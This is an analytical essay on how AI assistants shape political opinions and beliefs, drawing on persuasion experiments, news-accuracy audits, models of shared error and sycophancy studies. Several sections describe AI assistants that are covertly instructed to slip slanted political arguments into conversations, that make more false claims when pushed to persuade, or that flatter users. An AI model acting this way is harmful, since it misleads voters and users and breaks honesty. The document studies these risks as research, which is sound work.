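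The arguments also had little effect on the people who did see them. Among people who saw an argument for the assistant's assigned side, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered many openings for the subject went on to see more than twice as many arguments as people with few openings, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

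The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). But they didn't send noticeably fewer messages, so it is uncertain whether a company that tried this would lose many customers.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that some features of the experiment exaggerate the danger and others understate it. Opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to change than opinions about basic income, and participants were paid to chat, unlike ordinary users. But the hidden instruction was deliberately mild, and a less scrupulous company could push harder, at a greater risk of getting caught. The researchers also hadn't trained the models to persuade, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

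### When the user raises the subject

In a side test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the assistant, randomly assigning each person to one of two versions. One argued that social media is good for mental health, without disclosing its instructions, and the other presented both sides. Afterwards, people who used the slanted version were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those who used the other version. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

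The social media test is closer than the basic income experiment to what would happen if a parent asked a slanted assistant whether social media was harming a teenager. The parent wants to know, and the whole answer is about the subject. The slant can also affect which studies the assistant looks up. In the basic income experiment, the argument was an aside in an answer about something else. Velez and colleagues liken the social media test to their open conversation, since they told people what to discuss in both. But the open chatbot's purpose was obvious, and people rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that talked about autumn. Users of the slanted assistant had much less reason to be wary.

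The side test is still an imperfect model of ordinary use. People paid to discuss social media may care less about the answer than a worried parent does, and so may be easier to persuade. The researchers also did not register their analysis of the side test in advance, although they had done so for the main experiment.

The danger from slanted answers therefore depends heavily on how often people ask. On the researchers' platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in late September, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. But people ask more as the vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was more than 5% on Election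 Day, around ten times the September figure.

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ask at least once is higher. If 0.5% of conversations concern an election and someone has 50 conversations during the campaign, the chance that at least one concerns the election is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. The true figure is probably lower, because a few enthusiasts account for many of the election conversations. Pew found that 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information, which is about one in six chatbot users.

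Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also finds that users want information rather than recommendations. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide when the vote was on a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters often know little about these contests and have few other sources to consult, so they may be more likely to ask a chatbot, and more influenced by its answer, than in a race for governor. The advice can be poor even without a deliberate slant. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

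Claude may not be typical of AI assistants. Epoch AI estimates that about 4% of American adults used it in a given week in spring 2026, and those people may be more or less interested in politics than the much larger number who use ChatGPT.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied the third term, the effect when the subject does come up. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, in most cases with one of 19 AI models that was trying to change their view. The statements covered 707 issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with a model moved people 41% to 52% further than reading a 200-word message the same model had written.

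Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How the developer trained the model afterwards could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. They had a small, freely available model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the effect of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

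The most persuasive of the eight instructions researchers gave the models was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told models only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the share for the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The errors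 may be a by-product of making so many claims.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which instructing models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive.

They also compared a campaign video with a conversation with AI, both about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The video, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds, raised support by 13.5 points, and the conversation raised it by about 20. Velez and colleagues note that campaign advertisements have only a small effect on how people see candidates, about the size of their own covert effect. The difference is partly that voters have firmer views of candidates than of college fees, but experiments that measure opinions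 immediately, in a survey with nothing else competing for attention, have long produced larger effects than campaigns do. The 20-point effect of AI would probably shrink similarly in a real campaign.

AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did.

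AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Whether people felt that a speaker had lied to them had almost nothing to do with the proportion of the speaker's claims that were false. All these conversations took place in writing, which suits AI, so the fundraisers might have done better in person.

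### How much lasts

Most of the effect on political opinions fades within months. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even so, any measurable effect after that long is remarkable for one conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes.

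Conspiracy theories seem to be an exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to what each had said. Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Perhaps it lasted because the model had addressed each person's own reasons for believing. Other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the method can also make beliefs less accurate.

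| Subject and persuader | Effect at once | Later effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues, GPT-4o | Not comparable | 36% to 42% of it after one month | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Political issues, several AI models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Political issues, skilled and unskilled people | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues |
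| Social media, slanted assistant | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks, 0.03 SD after about nine | Velez and colleagues |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4 Turbo | About 20% less belief | The same after two months | Costello and colleagues |

Nobody knows how long the effects on support for basic income lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they also couldn't measure how much of the open conversation's 21-point effect remained.

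A forecaster therefore has to choose a value for the last term that suits the question. If a conversation takes place in the week of an election, nearly all of its effect may remain on election day. If it takes place in January and the vote is in November, a tenth to a fifth is a more reasonable guess. Weekly conversations with the same assistant might renew the effect before it fades, but the basic income experiment provides no evidence of this.

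### Changing what people do

AI can also influence what people do without changing what they believe. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to discuss a real petition with an AI model, then gave them the chance to sign it with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

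The versions of AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause and needed a push to act.

The influence share would miss most of this effect, because it counts only changes of belief. An assistant that reminded one party's supporters to vote, but not the other's, could affect an election without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, so AI may have less influence on harder decisions. Its effect on behaviour can also be brief. The researchers who compared AI with experts also tested fundraising. AI raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Four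 and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Ordinary questions

Most people who ask an assistant about politics are using one that isn't trying to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute studied this ordinary use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In a survey just after the British election of July 2024, they found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues before the vote. When people were asked where they had got their political information, only 9% named chatbots, close to Pew's figure for the American midterms two years later.

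They then asked 1,147 people to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy). Some used a chatbot and others a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by similar amounts, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. Using a chatbot also moved people toward more progressive positions, so an assistant can shift political opinions even if nobody has told it to. Using a search engine moved people in the same direction by about the same amount.

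The study doesn't quite prove that chatbots and search are equally good. In its statistical model, the gain from doing research was 0.26 and the difference between the two methods was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends beyond that in both directions, so either method could still be noticeably better.

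In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to push people toward a randomly chosen view or to be sycophantic and support what they already thought. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed. This seems to conflict with the large effects in other experiments, but the participants had come to research facts, so they may have steered the conversation away from the model's arguments. Also, about half the time, the randomly chosen view was the one they already held.

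The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that chatbots left people better informed, which is true compared with doing no research. The result suggests that using a chatbot made little difference for people who would otherwise have searched the web, so AI had almost no influence on their beliefs. For people who would not have searched, AI was responsible for the whole improvement.

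### Do small effects matter at a billion users?

Simon, who also reported the nine-country survey of AI use, thinks fears of mass persuasion are greatly exaggerated. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future, and worries more that it will slowly erode trust in institutions. The basic income experiment supports the claim about elections. People who do raise politics with an assistant also probably follow it closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

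A small effect stays the same size in percentage terms whether an assistant has a thousand users or a billion. Opposing influences can also cancel out. An assistant may nudge a voter one way and an advertisement may push them the other way, and different companies' assistants may lean in different directions.

But one percentage point of a billion people is ten million people, and elections are sometimes close. Fox News may have decided the 2000 presidential election by shifting the vote less than one point in the towns it reached. Velez and colleagues warn that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close race. A slant in one company's AI would also push all its users the same way in every contest at once, and no opponent would be in the conversation to reply. In their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches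 varies far more than its power to persuade. AI could therefore become much more influential because people consult it more often about politics, even if models become no more persuasive.

A one-point effect barely changes what a typical person believes, and Simon is right that it is not mass persuasion. It matters mainly where a small difference changes the outcome for everyone, as in an election.

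### A slanted answer and ten million voters

Suppose ten million people are about to vote on a ballot measure, and a widely used assistant gives everyone who asks about it an answer slanted in favour. The next table gives a value for each term and a rough guess at how far wrong it could be.

| Term | Value | Could be wrong by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use this assistant | 30% | 1.5 | Assumption, since 49% of Americans use some chatbot |
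| Users who ask it about the measure | 10% | 2 | About one chatbot user in six sought information on the midterms |
| Effect on support | 7 points | 2 | The social media test |
| What remains on election day | 60% | 1.5 | The social media test after three weeks |

The 7 points are converted from the 0.168 SD in the social media test. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, each 0.1 SD moves about 4% of people across the line between no and yes. The conversion is rough, since for the open conversation about basic income it would turn 0.36 SD into 14 points, and the actual figure was 21.

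Support for the measure therefore rises by 0.3 × 0.1 × 7 × 0.6, or about 0.13 percentage points, which is 12,600 voters. Each of them switches sides, so the gap changes by about 25,000 votes. The slant would reverse the result only if the measure would otherwise have lost by less than a quarter of a point.

Since the formula multiplies its terms, their errors combine as factors. If they are unrelated, the combined factor is:

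**e^√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) = 3.1**

If the range for each factor in the table is an 80% range, the 80% range for the result is about 4,000 to 39,000 voters. At the upper end, the gap would change by 78,000 votes, or nearly 0.8 points. In a country that holds thousands of contests, a small share are that close.

The company could instead have its assistant slip in arguments to users who never ask about the measure. If these worked as well as the arguments about basic income, which moved the imaginary vote by 1 point, support would rise by 0.3 × 1, or 0.3 points. That is 30,000 voters, more than twice as many as the slanted answers would move. The effect on each person would be smaller, but the assistant could try to persuade all its users instead of only the tenth who ask. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.1 points even if the 30% is exactly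 right. It is also probably too high, since the researchers had to redesign their home page to get basic income mentioned to more than a third of users.

### The influence share in 2030

An assistant with no slant might change many people's minds without shifting average opinion. To estimate its influence share, a forecaster needs the episode share, *E*, and two other quantities. The first, *m*, is how often an AI episode changes a mind relative to an episode without AI. The second, *c*, is the fraction of the mind changes in AI episodes that would not have happened without AI.

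**influence share = (*E* × *m* × *c*) / (*E* × *m* + 1 − *E*)**

In the invented town, *E* was 10% and *c* was 25%. AI episodes changed a mind 12% of the time and other episodes 9.8% of the time, so *m* was 1.23. The formula gives 3%, as before.

The British comparison with web search suggests that *m* is near one for people who are looking something up, though an AI answer may well be less convincing than a conversation with a doctor. If *m* is one and *c* is a half, the central forecasts for 2030 imply an influence share of about 10% for health and 3% for voting. If *m* ranges from a half to two and *c* from a quarter to three quarters, the health share ranges from 3% to 26% and the voting share from under 1% to about 8%.

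Researchers could narrow these ranges by giving some people free access to a good assistant for a year, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups believe at the end. They would have to measure beliefs about whatever topics participants ask about, since an experiment on one political issue would miss most of the beliefs that AI changes.

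## What the forecast implies for honesty

In the central forecast, AI's share of information episodes roughly doubles by 2030, from about 10% to about 20%. The argument that honesty should then count for more has five steps:

1. More of what people believe will reach them through AI.
2. A few systems will supply most of it.
3. Many people will therefore pick up the same errors.
4. Errors that many people share are harder to notice and correct than errors that people make separately.
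5. Developers should therefore give honesty more weight, relative to their other goals, as AI's share grows.

The forecast supports the claim that AI's share will grow, except at the bottom of its range, where the share stays at about 10%. A few systems dominate. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI summaries on medical questions, puts Google's monthly users at 2.5 billion, and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week. But people who use the same system can get different answers, depending on how they word the question, what the system finds on the web that day, and which language they use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

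AI's growing share of what people believe is not enough reason to give honesty more weight. If twice as many people rely on an assistant, its errors do twice as much harm, but its speed and politeness also do twice as much good. A developer choosing between a blunt answer and a pleasant one therefore faces the same trade-off on a larger scale. Growth does justify spending more on things with a fixed cost, such as a team of fact-checkers, because the same work benefits more people. But for trade-offs within each answer, honesty gains weight only if the harm from errors grows faster than AI's share. The main reason to expect this is that many people will pick up the same errors.

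### The source that AI displaces

An assistant's error does no extra harm if the person would have picked up the same error elsewhere. What matters for the accuracy of people's beliefs is how AI compares with the source it displaces:

**change in wrong answers = AI episodes × (AI's error rate − the displaced source's error rate)**

In the invented town, 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly health episodes go through AI. If AI is wrong 5% of the time and the websites it displaces are wrong 8% of the time, AI prevents 30 wrong answers a week. Doubling its share would prevent 60. AI's growth would therefore make the town better informed, but a critic who counted only AI's 50 errors would conclude the reverse.

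This objection is a good reply to the claim that AI's growth must be bad for knowledge, but it doesn't reduce the value of making AI more accurate. If AI's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, the town gets 10 fewer wrong answers a week, or 20 fewer if AI's share doubles. That holds whether the websites are wrong 2% of the time or 20%.

The objection also shows that caution can leave people with more errors. Suppose the assistant refuses to answer 200 hard questions that it would have got wrong 6% of the time. It avoids 12 errors, but if people turn to the websites instead, they pick up 16.

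NPR, the American public radio network, compared chatbots with search engines in July 2026, working with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than the links below them.

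The chatbots' lead depends on what counts as a failure. They fully debunked the story only about three quarters of the time, and nearly a fifth of their answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. If muddled answers count as failures, chatbots failed about a quarter of the time. But NPR was lenient with search engines too. A results page passed if it had at least one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, though a user might have opened a different link. Google fairly objected that the questions were "rare", since few people ask about obscure propaganda. The British comparison found that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine on more ordinary political topics.

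AI learns from the sources it displaces. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. If AI takes readers and income away from the people who check facts, its error rate will probably rise. So even if AI informs people better than search does today, it could leave them worse informed in ten years.

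### The mathematics of shared error

Suppose *N* people each look up the same fact, and each has a chance *e* of ending up with the wrong answer. The correlation *c* measures how far their errors go together. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue about anyone else's, and 1 if everyone is right or wrong together. The variance of the fraction of people misled, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

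**variance = *e*(1 − *e*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*]**

When errors are independent, only the (1 − *c*)/*N* term remains, and it shrinks toward zero as the population grows because individual errors average out. The *c* term does not depend on population size, so it doesn't shrink. The next table uses an error rate of 5% and a population of one million.

| Correlation | Variance | Average number misled | Standard deviation |
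|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0475 × 0.000001 = 0.0000000475 | 50,000 | About 218 people |
| 0.5 | 0.0475 × 0.5 = 0.02375 | 50,000 | About 154,000 people |

The average is the same in both rows. With independent errors, the number of people misled is almost always between 49,500 and 50,500. If about 707,000 people relied on one assistant that gave them all the same answer, and the rest used separate sources, the correlation would be 0.5. About 15,000 people would then be misled on the 95% of questions the assistant gets right, and about 722,000 on the 5% it gets wrong.

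If each mistake harms only the person who makes it, the total harm is the same whether mistakes are shared or independent. A million people who each pick the wrong washing machine are no worse off for having picked the same one. The difference matters when people decide things together. If voters were each independently wrong about 5% of facts, a majority would almost never be wrong about a given fact, but if they all relied on one assistant with the same error rate, a majority would be wrong about one fact in 20.

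Sharing an assistant also makes errors harder to notice. If a misled person asks a friend, the friend has a 95% chance of knowing the right answer when errors are independent, but only a 47.5% chance when the correlation is 0.5. If the person asks three friends, all three would be wrong only once in 8,000 times when errors are independent. With the shared assistant, all three would agree with the misled person 27% of the time, leaving them more confident than before.

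Shared errors are harder to notice than separate ones, but they are easier to correct once somebody has noticed them, because a developer can fix one system for all its later users instead of having to track down 50,000 separate misunderstandings. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. People who had read the earlier answers probably never heard about the changes, so early detection is especially valuable.

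A correlation of 0.5 is far above what the forecast implies for most subjects. Two people can share an AI error only if both use AI, and the chance of that is the square of the episode share. Suppose four assistants have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the market, each gives all its users the same answer, and every other source makes its errors independently. The chance that two AI users share an assistant is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 42%. The correlation is then 0.1² × 0.42, or 0.0042, at an episode share of 10%, and 0.0168 at 20%.

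The correlation and the variance therefore quadruple when AI's share doubles, and the standard deviation of the number of people misled doubles, from about 14,000 to 28,000 in a million. Harm from errors can grow faster than AI's share in this way, but the effect is still modest at these levels. With 20% of episodes going through AI, the largest assistant would reach only 12% of people on a typical question, so it could not mislead a majority by itself. It could come much closer to doing so on questions that most people look up.

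The calculation also makes the older sources look better than they are. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same news agency story, including its mistakes. If their readers used several different assistants instead, the readers' errors could become less alike.

### Two models of AI and a crowd

People also influence one another, and AI systems learn from what people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an AI system trains on beliefs it helped to form. It starts from a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. Everyone begins with one imperfect but unbiased clue about some quantity, such as the rate of a vaccine's side effects, and nobody gets new evidence later. At best, everyone ends up believing the plain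 average of all the clues.

The researchers then add an AI system:

**AI's next answer = *ρ* × its last answer + (1 − *ρ*) × a weighted average of people's current beliefs**

The number *ρ* (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a system that updates more slowly. If AI's last answer was 60 and people's beliefs now average 70, its next answer is 61 when *ρ* is 0.9 and 69 when *ρ* is 0.1. People then mix this answer with what they hear from one another, and the cycle repeats.

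When a population consists of a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves, the majority's clues get too much weight even without AI. An AI system that updates quickly learns this distorted view and feeds it back to people. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain speed, practically no way of weighting the training data improves learning in all the societies they consider, while below that speed some ways do. A fast system may still help in a particular society, but its developer would need to know a lot about who talks to whom and who relies on AI.

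If the majority is twice the size of the minority, it should get two thirds of the weight in the training data. In the model, giving it more than 80% always makes learning worse, and it could easily get that much if it writes most of what is online. Deliberately favouring the minority helps only when the two groups are moderately separated. Learning always improves when each system specialises in one subject, learns only from people with first-hand knowledge of it, and those people rely on the system more than others do. Replacing such systems with one general system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

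The assumption that nobody gets new evidence is the hardest to accept, because a real assistant can read a trial report published yesterday, while the one in the model can draw only on what people already think. But the feedback is realistic, since so much new writing on the web now comes from AI. The model gives a good reason to train on original evidence and to avoid counting AI-written text as independent confirmation.

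Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, study a crowd that sees a single AI verdict. Users of a social network decide one after another whether a news story is true. Each has a private impression of the story, sees the same AI label, and sees what earlier users decided. The label is worth this many private impressions:

***k* = ln(*α*/(1 − *α*)) / ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))**

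Here *α* is the label's accuracy, *q* is the accuracy of one person's impression, and ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* is at least one, the first user follows the label regardless of their own impression. The second user therefore learns nothing from the first user's decision and follows the label too, as does everyone after them. A thousand people may then agree with the label without adding any evidence for it.

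Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time. A label that is right 75% of the time has a *k* of 1.3, so everyone follows it and the crowd is right 75% of the time. A label that is right 60% of the time has a *k* of 0.5, so early users still act on their own impressions, and later users can learn from them. The crowd then settles on the truth 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. That averages 78%, so the crowd is right more often with the less accurate label. But once a label is right more than about 84.5% of the time, the crowd does better by following it.

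Lu and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 judgments each. The AI label was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right only 51.5% of the time, so they should always have followed the label. The average person gave it about half as much weight as their own impression, although about a fifth of people gave it at least equal weight. Most people in the experiment trusted AI too little, which counts against the worry that everyone will trust it too much.

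The model assumes that a story is either true or false and that people's impressions are independent. It applies best to labels on social media. Other users can't see a person's conversations with an assistant, but people who consult the same assistant before posting or voting could still appear to confirm one another.

### What audits have found

The largest audit of AI assistants' news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, such as invented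 or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

The 20% figure is a better guide than the 45% figure to how many false beliefs the answers might cause, because a reader can learn something true from an answer that cites the wrong page. The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI for readers. They also did not put ordinary articles or search results through the same test, so the audit shows that assistants made many mistakes, but not whether they made more than the sources they replaced.

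The results are also more than a year old, and assistants were already improving. EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the BBC's part of the larger one. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether the improvement has lasted.

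Another audit that year, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, almost twice the rate of a year earlier. Chatbots had previously refused to discuss some topics or said their information was out of date. By 2025, they searched the web instead, and sometimes treated propaganda sites as credible. An audit that reports only errors would miss this trade-off between answering more questions and repeating fewer false claims, so audits should also report how many questions the system declined to answer and how many it answered correctly.

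*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages, although most of those pages were credible. NPR adds that only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked a citation. Health may be a weaker area. *Does the Citation Matter?* describes an audit in which the vast majority of summaries about pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards. Checking citations would not catch these omissions, because every sentence in such a summary could be true.

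In the surveys described earlier, most users noticed what they thought were errors, yet most trusted AI's answers anyway. These findings are compatible. If a person asks an assistant 13 questions a week and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, they have a 49% chance of getting at least one wrong answer that week, but they are still right to trust any single answer. However, users often can't tell which answer is wrong, and few check. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

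### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, leads to errors that differ between users. The same assistant may tell two people with opposite misconceptions that they each have a point. A friend who doesn't share the misconception could still correct either of them, but they may be less willing to listen after the assistant has agreed with them.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the true rule is "any three rising numbers", but a user thinks there is a 20% chance that it is "three rising even numbers". A sycophantic assistant offers an example that fits the user's idea, such as 8, 10, 12. Under the true rule, only about one example in eight would be all even, so the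 user reasonably takes this one as strong evidence and becomes 67% sure. A second such example makes the user 94% sure. Each example is accurate and the user's arithmetic is correct, but the user wrongly assumes that the assistant picked the examples at random.

People seem to make some allowance for AI's tendency to favor their existing views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with AI than without it, and decisions with a right answer became more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed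 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI would push people further apart.

Sycophancy still did some harm, because the narrowing disappeared when the researchers told AI to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people used to flattery discount it and are misled only when they get more than they expect. This would explain why people who used AI less often moved less from their initial leaning.

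Whether developers will reduce sycophancy depends partly on what users like. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model four personas and tested how often it kept to the right answer when a user pushed back. An "objective" persona, told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic persona. They then had 200 people discuss policy with one of the personas and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written.

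In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But they didn't rate the sycophantic personas higher than the ordinary model. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less. Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like. Companies therefore have little reason to add sycophancy, but a company that removes it may get worse ratings. Naveed and Fain tested only one set of instructions for objectivity, though, and a more tactful version might do better.

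### Priorities and tests

The forecast implies five priorities. Accuracy and resistance to sycophancy reduce the number of errors, so their value grows in proportion to the share of beliefs that reach people through AI. Stated uncertainty, visible sources and varied systems help people escape or notice errors that many of them have in common. As AI's share grows, these three should gain the most weight relative to goals such as speed and charm.

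OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. The constitution includes a version of the argument from scale: because Claude talks with so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Marchal and colleagues propose a standard for AI systems that shape what people know, whichever company makes them.

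| Priority | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Avoid factual errors | Sincerely assert only what Claude believes to be true | Meet an agreed standard in each field before wide release |
| Stated uncertainty | Express doubt when it could affect what the user does | Show neither more nor less confidence than Claude has | Separate fact, inference, opinion and speculation |
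| Visible sources | Rely on evidence from reliable sources | Be open about its reasoning | Provide an audit trail, and state what would prove the answer wrong |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Keep the facts the same however the user words the question | Avoid flattery and white lies | Respectfully challenge false assumptions |
| Varied systems | Covers only OpenAI's own models | Avoid making people's views more alike | Protect collections of knowledge that people have checked |

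The three documents agree most about accuracy and least about variety, which no company can provide alone. A developer can test whether an assistant is as accurate as the source it replaces by taking a random sample of real questions, collecting answers from the assistant and from people using ordinary search, and asking experts to grade both without knowing which is which. The sample should include extra questions about subjects such as medicine, where mistakes do the most harm. The developer should also repeat the test regularly, since a correct answer can go out of date. Marchal and colleagues give the example of a system that learns there is a new pope but doesn't update its account of the Church's views.

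An assistant that says when it is unsure can prevent shared errors, even if it knows no more than before. Suppose an assistant gets five of 100 answers wrong, but marks ten answers as doubtful, including four of the wrong ones. If users look up those ten elsewhere and find the truth, only one error remains. To test whether an assistant's stated confidence is accurate, a developer can group answers by how confident the assistant sounds and check how often each group is right. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. An assistant could avoid confident errors by hedging everything, so the test should penalise that too. The 2025 version of the Model Spec gives a suitable ranking, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

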